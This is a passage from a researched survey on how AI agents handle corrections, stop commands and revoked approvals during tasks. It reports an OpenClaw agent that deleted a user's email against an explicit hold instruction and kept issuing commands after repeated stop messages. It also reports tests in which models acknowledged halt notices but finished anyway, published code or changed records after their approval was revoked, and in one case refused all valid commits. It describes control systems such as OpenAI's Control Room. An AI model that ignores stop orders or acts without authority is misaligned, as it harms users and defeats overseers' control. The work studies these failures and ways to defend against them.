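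The final version completed as many tasks as GPT-Realtime-1.5 but hallucinated more. Some of these hallucinations contradicted what the background agent had reported, so a caller can hear something false even though the database ends up correct. Penalizing delegation also undid part of the safety improvement, which suggests that a live model makes more mistakes when it has a reason to answer alone.

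These results provide little evidence about missed corrections, because the caller never interrupted. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues had the caller ask an unrelated question while the background agent was working. The final model answered the two requests in the expected order 87.8 percent of the time. The model had to keep track of both requests, but the caller didn't change either one.

Newer systems do much better on the full τ-Voice test. In the leaderboard results Wang and colleagues report, GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra completed 81.7 percent of tasks, Jarvis 69.2 percent and GPT-Realtime 2 42.4 percent. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 35.3 percent, but 64 percent on the quieter version, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

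Jarvis's ledger and checks helped greatly when the speech model was Venus-Audio but only modestly when it was MiniCPM-o 4.5. With the same background model, replacing Qwen Audio Agent, a rival coordination program, with Jarvis raised the number of completed tasks out of 278 from 29 to 192 with Venus-Audio and from 29 to 38 with MiniCPM-o 4.5. On the self-corrections in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, Jarvis scored 11 out of 17 (64.7 percent), one more than GPT-Realtime.

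### Corrections that race against running work

Wang and colleagues note that callers in these benchmarks rarely change a request while the agent is working on it, so they built a test in which that always happens. Each of the 80 scripts introduced a correction, cancellation, change of task or interruption at a set moment, and they ran every script three times. They then removed Jarvis's safeguards one by one.

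| Version of Jarvis | Runs with outdated speech (of 240) | Runs with an outdated tool action | Runs that wrongly recorded an answer as heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the check on results | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the check on plans | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Without reports of what was played | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Checking only results is too late for an agent that acts, because the tool has already run. The check on plans prevents the outdated purchase. The last row covers answers that the user interrupted. Without reports from the user's device, the agent could treat a warning as delivered when nobody had heard all of it.

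The scripts in this test always supplied the correct decision, so the test shows that the checks work when the system has interpreted the user correctly. A second test had a model make the decisions, and the old task finished between 0.25 and 3 seconds after the user spoke. Jarvis's decision model applied the right change to the right task in 252 of 256 trials, but it stopped the old work in time in only 150 of 224. General language models in the same role were slower, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash stopping the old work in time in 77 trials and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 9. Even with a fast and accurate decision, a third of the outdated tasks ran to completion. The check on results kept most of their results from being spoken, and outdated speech reached the user in four trials.

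Shen and colleagues used AI models to rewrite the coordination software. Their simulator generates conversations with refinements, cancellations and badly timed results, and traces each failure to one of six modules. A coding agent then proposes a repair. Over ten rounds, the share of conversations handled correctly rose from 54.6 to 85.3 percent. The score excludes cases in which the speech model failed to hear the request properly, so at least some misunderstandings are not counted as coordination failures. The repairs also increased unnecessary delegation from 3.9 to 6.6 percent.

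Information can also expire without anyone speaking. A version of Jarvis that watches video games gives each fact it reads from the screen a time limit, because a teammate may die between the player's question and the answer. In one test, the evidence behind some advice expired while the advice was waiting to be played. The player heard 12.3 seconds of outdated advice without a second check and none with it. When the evidence expired partway through the advice, the check stopped the speech almost immediately, but the player had already heard the beginning.

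## Corrections and stop commands that arrive during a task

People usually correct a spoken request within seconds, but an agent sorting an inbox or editing software may have been working for an hour when a correction arrives. By then, its plans, half-finished work and pending tool calls all depend on the old instructions. A stop command faces the same obstacles, and the agent may do irreversible damage before the command takes effect.

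### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had deleted her email. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the agent had worked on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting without asking.

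The blogger Willison (2026) quoted Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

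The original instruction seems to have disappeared while the agent was working. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary, a process called *compaction*. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The test inbox was presumably too small to reveal the fault.

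A safer design stores standing limits separately and adds them back after every compaction, because a consistent memory can't restore a rule that the newest summary leaves out. The software can also withhold the delete command until the user approves a list of what will be deleted, so that the limit holds even if it is missing from the model's context.

The stop messages were a separate failure. The screenshot shows that Yue sent them, but not that the model read them. They may have waited in a queue until the run ended, as some of OpenClaw's settings allow, or they may have reached the model, which then overlooked them or carried on regardless. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an OECD incident record, says the agent "ignored her commands", which suggests disobedience, but the screenshot doesn't establish that.

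Yue's posts don't show which of these happened. Her account of the compaction may also be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and hadn't worked out whether she had missed one. The number of emails deleted is also uncertain. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, TechBriefly (2026) put the number at more than 200, and the AI-generated summary in the OECD record put it at hundreds.

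### Corrections that arrive while a model is reasoning

In an experiment, researchers can rule out a delivery failure by placing the correction directly in the model's input. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, a study first released in October 2025, did this with math and programming problems. They first let a model *M* solve a problem *q* without interruption and recorded its reasoning *r*. They then kept only the first part of the reasoning, up to a point *X* between 10 and 90 percent of the way through, added an update *u*, and let the model continue:

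*M*(*q*, *r*(up to *X*), *u*) → (*r*′, *a*′)

The model produces new reasoning *r*′ and an answer *a*′, which counts as correct only if it accounts for the update. The old reasoning stays in the input, so the model has to reconcile a short correction with possibly thousands of tokens of its own reasoning based on the old conditions.

GPT-5 wrote the updates, and the researchers checked by hand that each was necessary. In the math problems, they changed a condition such as a number, and the update restored the original. In the programming problems, the update changed the starter code or added constraints and test cases. When the models were given the altered problems without the updates, they almost never gave the original answers, so they were probably not reciting memorized solutions.

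The main results cover three open models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the update came late. AsyncReasoning also did worse when information came late, although it was designed to accept new input while thinking.

The most common cause was what Wu and colleagues call *self-doubt*, in which the model questions the update and continues its original reasoning. In one programming problem, a jury's scores originally range from 0 to *y*, and the update changes the minimum to 1. A model that had read the update returned to the 0 in the problem statement and kept weighing it against the 1. Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80 percent of the errors when the update came 30 percent of the way through.

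The models treated their earlier work differently. GPT-OSS seldom doubted an update. In the programming tasks, with some added guidance, its accuracy stayed about the same no matter when the update arrived, and it used at most 110 percent of the reasoning it needed without an update, so it could keep much of its earlier work. Qwen3 remained fragile on programming even with the guidance. In math problems, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 responded to updates far better than the 1.7-billion version.

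The guidance was a short passage added after the update and written as if it were the model's own thinking. It stated that the update came from the user and that the model needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the problem on the two easier math sets and reduced it on the harder math and programming tasks. A paraphrase worked equally well. In a product, the software should add such a passage only after confirming who sent the update. Otherwise, it would tell the model that an attacker's message came from the user.

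Wu and colleagues also tested a limited form of stop command, in which the software closed the model's reasoning section and made it answer. On hard problems, models that were cut off early often continued to reason inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they wrote this reasoning as code comments. When the software only asked for a faster answer, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS sometimes abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30 percent. Telling an agent to hurry may therefore lead to a worse decision than waiting for it or stopping it.

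### Corrections that arrive during a web task

An agent that uses websites also leaves its earlier decisions in forms, filters and shopping carts, where they remain even if the model accepts a correction. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. They altered each request so that the user later had to add a missing detail, correct a wrong one or withdraw an unnecessary one. By default, they sent the update after 60 percent of the number of steps the agent had taken in a run without it.

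The table shows the share of tasks completed, calculated from the study's counts of successes and failures. The last column covers agents that worked on the wrong request and never received the revision.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction | No revision received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% | 5% |
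| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% | 1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% | 2% |

The agents clearly used the revisions, since they almost never succeeded without them. But we can't tell from the table how many failures the interruption caused, because some of these agents would have failed even with the complete, correct request from the start, and Zou and colleagues didn't test them that way.

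An agent can receive a correction without applying it to the website it is using. In one example, a user asks whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University takes longer. The agent opens a map, enters a starting point and requests a route. The user then says that the trip starts from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changes the starting point and has the site recalculate both routes before answering.

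Agents that succeeded usually built on their earlier work. For additions, Zou and colleagues compared runs with and without the update on tasks where both succeeded. All six models averaged fewer actions with the update, from 0.6 fewer for Mistral to 3.9 fewer for Sonnet, so they were not simply starting again. These averages cover only 9 to 21 tasks per model. On tasks where both runs failed, the update often led to longer planning that didn't help. Haiku, for instance, generated about 2,600 more tokens.

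The researchers also varied the timing of the update. Opus completed 47 percent of tasks when the update came a fifth of the way through and 57 percent when it came four-fifths of the way through, while Sonnet's rate fell from 47 to 42 percent. Zou and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can repair late mistakes and that weaker ones get stuck on them. However, the evidence for the weaker models is unreliable because the published results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four timings, which is almost certainly an error.

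The study used only updates that left the agent's earlier progress valid, so none of these corrections involved undoing lasting harm. If a customer cancels an order that the agent has already placed, the agent has to understand the cancellation, and the customer also needs a refund.

### Delivery, noticing and obeying

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) made sure that every stop command reached the model, then measured separately whether the model noticed the command and whether it obeyed.

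The agents had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. After the first or second command, the software sent a halt notice telling automated agents to issue no further commands and report back. It either appended the notice to the output of the agent's last command or inserted the same text as a message in the conversation. An agent was counted as stopping if it issued no more commands, and as acknowledging the halt if its final message mentioned it. A later experiment repeated the test with the notice only in command output, and included a Google model.

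| Model | Place of the halt notice | Delivered | Acknowledged | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Tool output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated | Tool output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tool output | 20 | 19 | 16 |

Moving the stop notice into the conversation made the OpenAI models acknowledge it every time, but they still finished the job. They issued about 2.5 more commands on average, then mentioned in their summaries that someone had asked them to stop. Gemini stopped in 80 percent of its 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of 56 to 94 percent.

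An agent may have good reason to distrust a halt notice in tool output. Attackers can hide instructions in web pages and files, so developers train models to treat such text as data. This doesn't explain why the OpenAI models continued after a halt notice in the conversation. Munirathinam attributes that to a drive to complete the task, and notes that some agents may have been wrapping up rather than defying the order. Finishing this short, harmless task took only two or three more read-only commands, but an agent deleting email could do a lot of damage while wrapping up.

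Obedience before a task also didn't predict obedience during one. In another experiment, the server displayed a notice at login telling automated agents to leave. GPT-4o-mini left in 20 of 20 trials and Gemini in 11 of 20, the reverse of their ranking on the halt test. Operators therefore can't tell from a login test whether an agent will stop when told to during a task.

These tests were small and mostly used older models, such as GPT-4o from 2024. Newer models may respond differently, so developers need to test each one. But if the model in the inbox incident behaved like GPT-4o, it could have read all of Yue's messages and kept deleting.

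### Enforcing a stop outside the model

Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop out of the model. A small program read every tool result before the model did and ended the run as soon as it found the halt notice. It stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models. When the models only received the request to stop, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23 percent). Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those stops, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100 trials.

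The program can't fail once a notice reaches it, so the perfect score mainly confirms that it worked with six models' ways of calling tools. It also stopped none of the 60 runs that had no halt notice. But the tools were simulated, and the program checks for a notice only when a tool returns a result. If a tool runs for ten minutes, a notice in its output could take that long to arrive, and the tool may do harm in the meantime.

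Canceling a run from outside doesn't necessarily stop its tools either. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The standard was that a run should have no further effects once the person or program that canceled it sees that it has stopped. The tests used no language model, so any failure had to come from the framework.

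The fault usually involved tools running in a separate *thread*, a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. When someone cancels the run, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports the cancellation, but the thread can still send an email a moment later. Khan found such *orphaned* effects in every framework where the test could be built. Time limits had a similar flaw. Some frameworks reported that time had run out, but the effect still occurred afterward. One framework did not allow time limits on tools it couldn't cancel.

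AgentScope, an open-source framework from Alibaba, uses the cancellation mechanism in Python's asyncio library to handle interruptions. When a user interrupts, AgentScope cancels the task producing the reply and runs a routine that responds to the interruption. The agent can then continue the conversation without a restart. But the cancellation takes effect only when the running code next pauses to wait for something, and it can't kill a thread. Khan didn't test AgentScope, but a tool that runs in a separate thread would pose the same risk there.

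Khan built SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every effect before it happens. After a cancellation, it blocks all further effects from that run, so an orphaned thread can keep running but can't send email. The gate added about one millisecond per write and blocked all the violations in Khan's tests. It controls only effects that pass through it, so a tool with its own route to the mail server would bypass it.

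### Versioned execution

A correction often replaces only part of the work. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to change an *API*, the set of functions that other programs call, and the agent starts reading the project's files. The user then tells the agent to leave the API alone and change only the code that implements it. The old plan is now wrong, but the agent still needs files it has already read.

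*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes RETIRE, an NVIDIA system that handles such changes in the model server, the software that runs the model and sends its output to the agent program. In vLLM, a widely used open-source server, aborting a request removes its future work from the schedule but doesn't recall tokens already waiting for delivery or computation already sent to the graphics processor. In 18 tests, the agent program received a total of 170 tokens from old requests after aborting them. That is about nine tokens per test, which can be enough to complete a short command.

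RETIRE gives each attempt at a piece of work a version number and attaches it to every request, output and block of memory. Only the current version may deliver output. When the agent program replaces version 1 with version 2, the server takes five steps:

1. **Advance.** The server makes version 2 current. It rejects output from version 1 from then on, even if the model generated it earlier.
2. **Fence.** It launches no more work for version 1 and brings the running work to a safe stopping point, after which that work can no longer change shared memory.
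3. **Align.** It compares the old and new inputs and finds the longest opening stretch they have in common. It marks the stored computation for that stretch as reusable if the work on it was complete and the model's settings match.
4. **Resume.** Version 2 starts from the reusable computation and processes only the text that differs.
5. **Reclaim.** The server frees the rest of version 1's memory in the background.

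The old plan is blocked from producing output before the server selects what to keep, so a delay in the later steps can't let outdated text through.

An ordinary abort has two main delays, waiting for the old work to reach a stopping point and processing the whole new input:

*T*(abort) = *T*(tail) + *T*(full)

RETIRE replaces them with three shorter ones:

*T*(versioned) = *T*(safe) + *T*(align) + *T*(suffix)

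Here *T*(safe) is the time to reach a safe stopping point, *T*(align) is the time to choose what to reuse, and *T*(suffix) is the time to process the rest of the input. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and an input of 8,192 tokens to measure how long the new version took to produce its first token after a change.

| Method | Median time to first token | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Abort and start again | 1,127 ms | – |
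| Stop old work faster | 1,068 ms | 5.6% |
| Reuse valid computation | 1,011 ms | 10.3% |
| Both | 951 ms | 17.1% |

RETIRE's speed is within about 2 percent of the existing method's if the server's ordinary cache still holds everything the new version can use. It can be almost seven times as fast if other users' requests have pushed the shared text out of memory. When nobody changes anything, the extra checks slow text generation by about 1 percent.

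RETIRE had its largest advantage when changes came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes in a month of coding-agent records. Users interrupted 24 times in those two minutes. With ordinary aborts, old requests piled up and delivered 40,499 outdated tokens, and only three of the nine final versions produced any output. RETIRE delivered no outdated tokens, and all nine final versions made progress. The replay used artificial inputs with no text in common, so the advantage came from faster stopping rather than reuse.

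The server reuses results only for text that appears in both the old and new inputs, so reuse doesn't by itself carry over the old plan. The agent program determines what that text is. If it leaves the old reasoning in the new input, the model may keep following it, as the models tested by Wu and colleagues did. If it removes the reasoning, the model loses any useful conclusions, but the server can still reuse its results for the shared files. Versioned execution thus reduces the recomputation needed after removal, which should favor removing the old reasoning when the correction concerns safety.

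The server has no control over tools. If version 1 has already sent a command to delete a folder, advancing to version 2 won't cancel that command. AgentScope's cancellation reaches the agent program, where it can interrupt some tools, but AgentScope doesn't check each output's version on delivery. A complete stop would need both that check in the server and something like Khan's gate in front of the tools.

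### OpenAI's 35-second stop

Some operators need to stop many agents at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for models in development, including a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, and the system covers all research jobs that generate model output.

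*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a running job. A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. When the job next requests model output, the server checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The stop can be delayed because a cache of recent permissions may still list the job as allowed. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

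This is bounded staleness with a limit of 35 seconds. A job also needs continuing permission to run, which reverses the usual default. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the server refuses all requests until service returns, which stops harmless jobs too.

An agent can still do a lot in 35 seconds. If it issues a command every five seconds, it has time for seven more, and one command can delete thousands of files or send a secret to another computer. The full period of exposure is also longer than 35 seconds. If people or monitors take *d* seconds to notice a problem and decide to act, and tools already running take another *w* seconds to finish, harm can continue for up to

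*d* + 35 + *w* seconds

after it begins. Shortening the cache delay affects only the middle term. Faster monitoring reduces *d*, while *w* depends on whether anyone can stop the tools themselves. A script that deletes files in a loop needs no further output from the model, so it will run until it finishes or someone stops it separately.

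## Approvals withdrawn between the agent's decision and its action

Unlike a stop command, which ends everything an agent is doing, a withdrawn approval forbids only one action, and the agent may carry on with the rest of its work. To enforce the withdrawal, the software has to record which approval each action relies on and check that the approval is still valid before the action takes effect.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) begins with an agent that is about to deploy a new version of a program. The agent reads the approval, but the owner revokes it while the agent is preparing the request. The program file, its destination and its specification have not changed, so every version number matches when the deployment service checks. The service deploys the program and reports success, although the agent no longer has permission.

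The 12-second invoice payment failed in much the same way, but there the version number belonged to the approval, so comparing it just before paying would have shown that the approval had been withdrawn. In this example the version number belongs to the file, so checking it can't reveal a change in the approval, which a different service stores.

### Seventeen flaws in agent products

Santos-Grueiro looked for similar failures in security advisories, which are notices of known software flaws. The search covered OpenClaw and two coding agents, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. To qualify, an advisory had to name a repaired version, some form of approval or policy, and a lasting effect that went beyond what the approval or policy allowed. Seventeen advisories qualified, 13 for OpenClaw and two each for Cursor and Claude Code.

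In five of the 17, something changed between the approval and the action.

| Product | What had permission | What changed before the action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The contents of the script |
| OpenClaw | A command | The program that the command's name referred to |
| OpenClaw | A working folder | The place that a link to the folder pointed to |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting for another machine | The operator's policy, which became stricter |
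| Cursor | An entry for an outside tool | The command in that entry |

Queued actions are the clearest case of an outdated permission. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026), OpenClaw did not check queued actions against the current rules when it delivered them, so an action could go through under a rule that the operator had since tightened. The repaired version checks again at delivery. Santos-Grueiro notes that the receiving machine carries out the action later still, so the repair shortens the time in which a permission can become outdated but doesn't eliminate it. The US government's National Vulnerability Database classes the flaw as a low-severity time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) failure in *CVE-2026-35648 Detail*.

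The script flaw took two attempts to repair. GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026) describes a first repair on 7 March 2026 that tied each approval to the script's contents, but only for some kinds of script. A review the next day found two kinds it didn't cover, and OpenClaw's developers released a complete repair on 9 March.

Cursor's users approve an outside tool once, and Cursor then starts it when needed. Up to version 1.2.4, Cursor continued to trust an approved tool after someone edited its configuration, so a person with access to a shared project could replace a harmless command with a malicious one. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), an entry in the public list of known software flaws, rates this one as high severity. Cursor now asks for a new approval when the configuration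 changes.

In the other 12 advisories, the approval had never covered the action's effect, and nothing changed before the agent acted. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, describes approvals that did not record which machine they were for, so an approval for one machine also worked on another. In Claude Code, according to NVD, a user's trust in one folder could extend to a different folder. These are not staleness failures, because rereading the approval just before the action would have found it still in force and still too vague. To prevent them, the software has to record more precisely what the person approved.

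The 17 advisories can't show how common such flaws are. Most concern one product, the search covered only published flaws that had a fix, and Santos-Grueiro decided which category each advisory belonged to. A language model that applied the same rules agreed with 18 of 21 decisions about which advisories to include.

Software for building agents leaves similar gaps. LangChain's approval feature and OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, both run an approved tool call without rereading the approval or checking whether the outside world has changed. When a tool runs, OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up a decision tied to that call and its arguments, but this covers only one of the conditions an approval may depend on.

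### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, a strict form of commit-time check. It allows an effect only if at least one complete and current *justification* for exactly that effect exists at the moment of commit. A justification has up to five parts, which the examples below apply to a deployment.

| Part | What must hold at commit | Example |
|---|---|---|
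| Grant | Someone entitled to approve the effect has done so and has not withdrawn the approval | The release manager's approval is still in force |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | The specification is the version that the manager reviewed |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to finish first has finished | The agent that runs the tests has reported back |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect exactly | The file, destination and operation are the ones the manager approved |
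| Path | The agent's route to the action is still open | Nobody has canceled the line of work that produced the request |

Every policy requires a grant and a binding, and whoever writes the policy decides which other parts each kind of effect requires. Each claim must come from the service that holds the authoritative record of that fact. For example, an approval service supplies the claim about the grant, and the service that stores the specification supplies the claim about its version. The agent can pass along reference numbers for justifications but can't create or change the claims in them, so a model that makes a mistake or is manipulated can't approve its own action.

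An action may have several justifications. If two managers each approve a deployment and either approval is enough, the deployment is still permitted after one withdraws. Checking only the withdrawn approval would block it, so commit-time authorization checks every justification the agent presents and refuses the action only if none is complete.

For justifications *J* and required parts *s*, the rule is:

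there is a *J* such that, for every *s*, part *s* of *J* is valid

It is easy to program a weaker rule by accident:

for every *s*, there is a *J* such that part *s* of *J* is valid

The weaker rule lets the software combine a grant from one justification with a premise from another, which Santos-Grueiro calls *evidence pooling*. In the example given, approval 3 permits a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes that approval.

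| | Still in force? | Ticket version it covers | Is that the current version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No | 8 | Yes |

If software checks for a live approval and, separately, for an approval that matches the current version, both checks will pass. The software will then change the ticket, although no live approval covers version 8.

Reading more recent data doesn't help, because both answers are already up to date. Reading everything from a single snapshot doesn't help either, although it would have prevented the agent from combining an old destination with a new travel budget. Here, both claims about the ticket are true at the same moment, but they belong to different approvals.

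The remedy is to label every claim with the justification it belongs to and reject any mixture of claims from different justifications. The software must also take the version number from the approval record. If it used the version the agent had most recently seen, it could label approval 3 as covering version 8. Computer-checked proofs in the paper show that any justification the check accepts contains a live approval for the current version, provided that the services issue honest claims with unique labels and the policy requires a premise. This guarantee doesn't cover the paper's prototypes with separate approval and ticket services, because they don't fully meet those conditions.

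Evidence pooling has so far appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed. In a LangChain test, software without the label check made the unauthorized change, and adding the check prevented it.

### How agents respond to a notice, a status tool or silence

A developer could leave the service unchanged, tell the model when its authority changes, and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks in which an agent read a record, prepared a change and wrote it to a local service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held.

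When the agent's first preparation or write returned, the test either withdrew the approval, changed the record's version or canceled the agent's line of work. In one arrangement, the agent received no signal. In another, it received a factual notice along with the result of its preparation, and in a third, it had a tool for checking the status at any time. Each task ran with two different changes, which made 36 runs per model for each arrangement. A separate program used the services' own records to decide whether each effect was authorized.

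The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the model checked status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 (69%) | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 (83%) | 0 | 22 (61%) | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 (77%) | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 (63%) | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 (94%) | 10 (28%) | 32 (89%) | 6 |
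| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 (72%) | 15 (42%) | 26 (72%) | 0 |

Fable's figures cover fewer runs because Anthropic's filter against cyber misuse refused 107 of its 288 runs in the whole study. The refusals varied by task, so the remaining runs are not a random sample.

The first column is a poor measure of obedience because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent couldn't detect the change with its ordinary tools, so any agent that finished the task broke the rule. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change by rereading the record. Gemma still completed 13 of these without authority, Qwen 11, Sonnet 9 and GPT 8. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered. The models had the rule in their instructions but often didn't check whether its conditions still held.

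A notice works only if the model can read it before acting, and a model that sends several commands at once can't read a notice between them. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the write command together with the preparation, so it missed the notice rather than disobeying it.

To isolate the effect of the notice, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change, after which one run received the notice and the other received no signal. In these pairs, the notice came before any write reached the service. Across 32 pairs, Gemma completed the task without authority in all 32 runs with no signal and in eight with the notice. The OpenAI models in Munirathinam's tests similarly continued after halt messages. Qwen completed the task despite the notice in three of 22 pairs, and GPT, Fable and Sonnet never did.

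The status tool helped GPT almost as much as a notice because GPT used it in nearly every run. Sonnet complied with every notice but rarely used the tool, so the tool helped it much less. Checking the status didn't always prevent unauthorized effects. Fable checked in 13 of 27 runs, and 18 of the 27 contained an unauthorized effect, so at least four runs had both a check and an unauthorized effect. The published counts don't show whether Fable checked too late or ignored the result.

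A model may also avoid unauthorized actions by refusing too often. In another test, models received a report on whether a record was still valid and had to commit or abort without investigating. GPT committed only four of 215 invalid records, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, asking for a further check that the test didn't allow. Sonnet committed none of the invalid records and aborted 32 of the valid ones. Qwen committed 207 of the invalid records and all of the valid ones. The service tasks were a better test of GPT and Sonnet because the models could look things up. Both completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed.

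### Full marks for an unauthorized action

An agent that acts on a revoked approval can appear fully successful. τ-bench, a text-based set of customer-service tasks, scores an agent by comparing the shop's final database with the correct one. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission that the customer's account could withdraw. He kept the permission outside the shop's database and left the official scoring program unchanged.

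When the test revoked the permission just before the first change, GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma made the change in all 12 of their combined runs. Qwen, which rarely finished these tasks, did so in one of three. The scoring program gave full credit to all 13 changes because the database looked the same as it would have after a permitted change. When the service enforced the permission, it blocked every change attempted after the revocation, and the agents scored nothing for stopping. Developers who select or train agents on such scores therefore have no reason to prefer one that notices a revocation. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorization alongside task success.

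In a longer experiment, OpenHands agents fixed one of two old bugs in Requests, a popular software library, then tested the fix and published it. A release service outside the agents' control held separate permissions for publishing to production, where real users would receive the code, and to staging, a trial area. The agents had instructions to use staging if they lost permission for production.

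Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, even when nothing changed, so their runs show little about revocation. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each had four runs in every arrangement.

| What happened | What the release service checked | Result in 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody revoked the permission | Permission and code version | 12 published to production |
| The owner silently revoked it after the agent read it | Code version only | 12 published to production without permission |
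| The owner silently revoked it after the agent read it | Permission and code version | 11 published to staging, 1 stopped |
| The owner revoked it and the agent could see this | Permission and code version | 12 published to staging |

All the code from these three models passed its tests, including the code they published without permission, so a quality check would not have caught the problem. None of the agents checked whether it still had permission before first trying to publish, but nearly all of them found the permitted alternative once the service's refusal alerted them. An agent without instructions about staging might have had more trouble.

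The service tasks, which had no such obvious fallback, gave more mixed results. In 42 of each model's 108 runs with both a change and an enforced check, the agent could regain authority, for instance by rereading the record or finishing a missing step. GPT regained it in 30 runs, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable regained it in all 29 runs that its provider answered. In the other 66 runs, the owner had withdrawn the authority permanently, so the right outcome was to stop.

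### Enforcing the approval at the service

Santos-Grueiro's program for commit-time authorization, CommitGate, stands between the agent and the service that makes the effect permanent. A request goes through three steps:

1. A trusted program called an *adapter* collects signed claims from the services that own the facts.
2. CommitGate verifies the claims and looks for one complete justification. If it finds none, it refuses the request.
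3. The service checks the authority again in the same indivisible step as the change.

CommitGate's early check can go out of date, so safety depends on the last step. A service that does all the checking itself is just as safe without CommitGate, but using it gives the service earlier refusals, a clearer report of which evidence was missing, and selection software that other services can share. CommitGate's main module has 227 lines and ran unchanged on several different services.

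In tests on three small services, each method faced 12 permitted and 12 forbidden requests. A final recheck of the record before the write let through nine forbidden requests, including every one that lost its authority after the check. A check made as part of the write blocked all 12 forbidden requests. Every method allowed all 12 permitted requests.

Santos-Grueiro then put the approval and the ticket in separate services and ran 300 requests. A method that compared only the ticket's version let through every request whose approval the owner had revoked. Rereading both services caught approvals revoked before the reading, but not those revoked after it. Only the method that bound the two services together stopped requests in both cases.

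Telling the model that circumstances have changed doesn't help if the model isn't running at the time. In LangChain's approval process, the model requests a change, the software pauses for a person's decision, and then the software carries out the request. In 23 test runs, someone edited the ticket during the pause. LangChain by itself made all 28 pending changes because the model had no turn to reconsider them. CommitGate's adapter refused all 28 in matching runs. After a refusal, GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma reread the ticket in all 20 of their runs, then made 19 changes with fresh authority and none without it.

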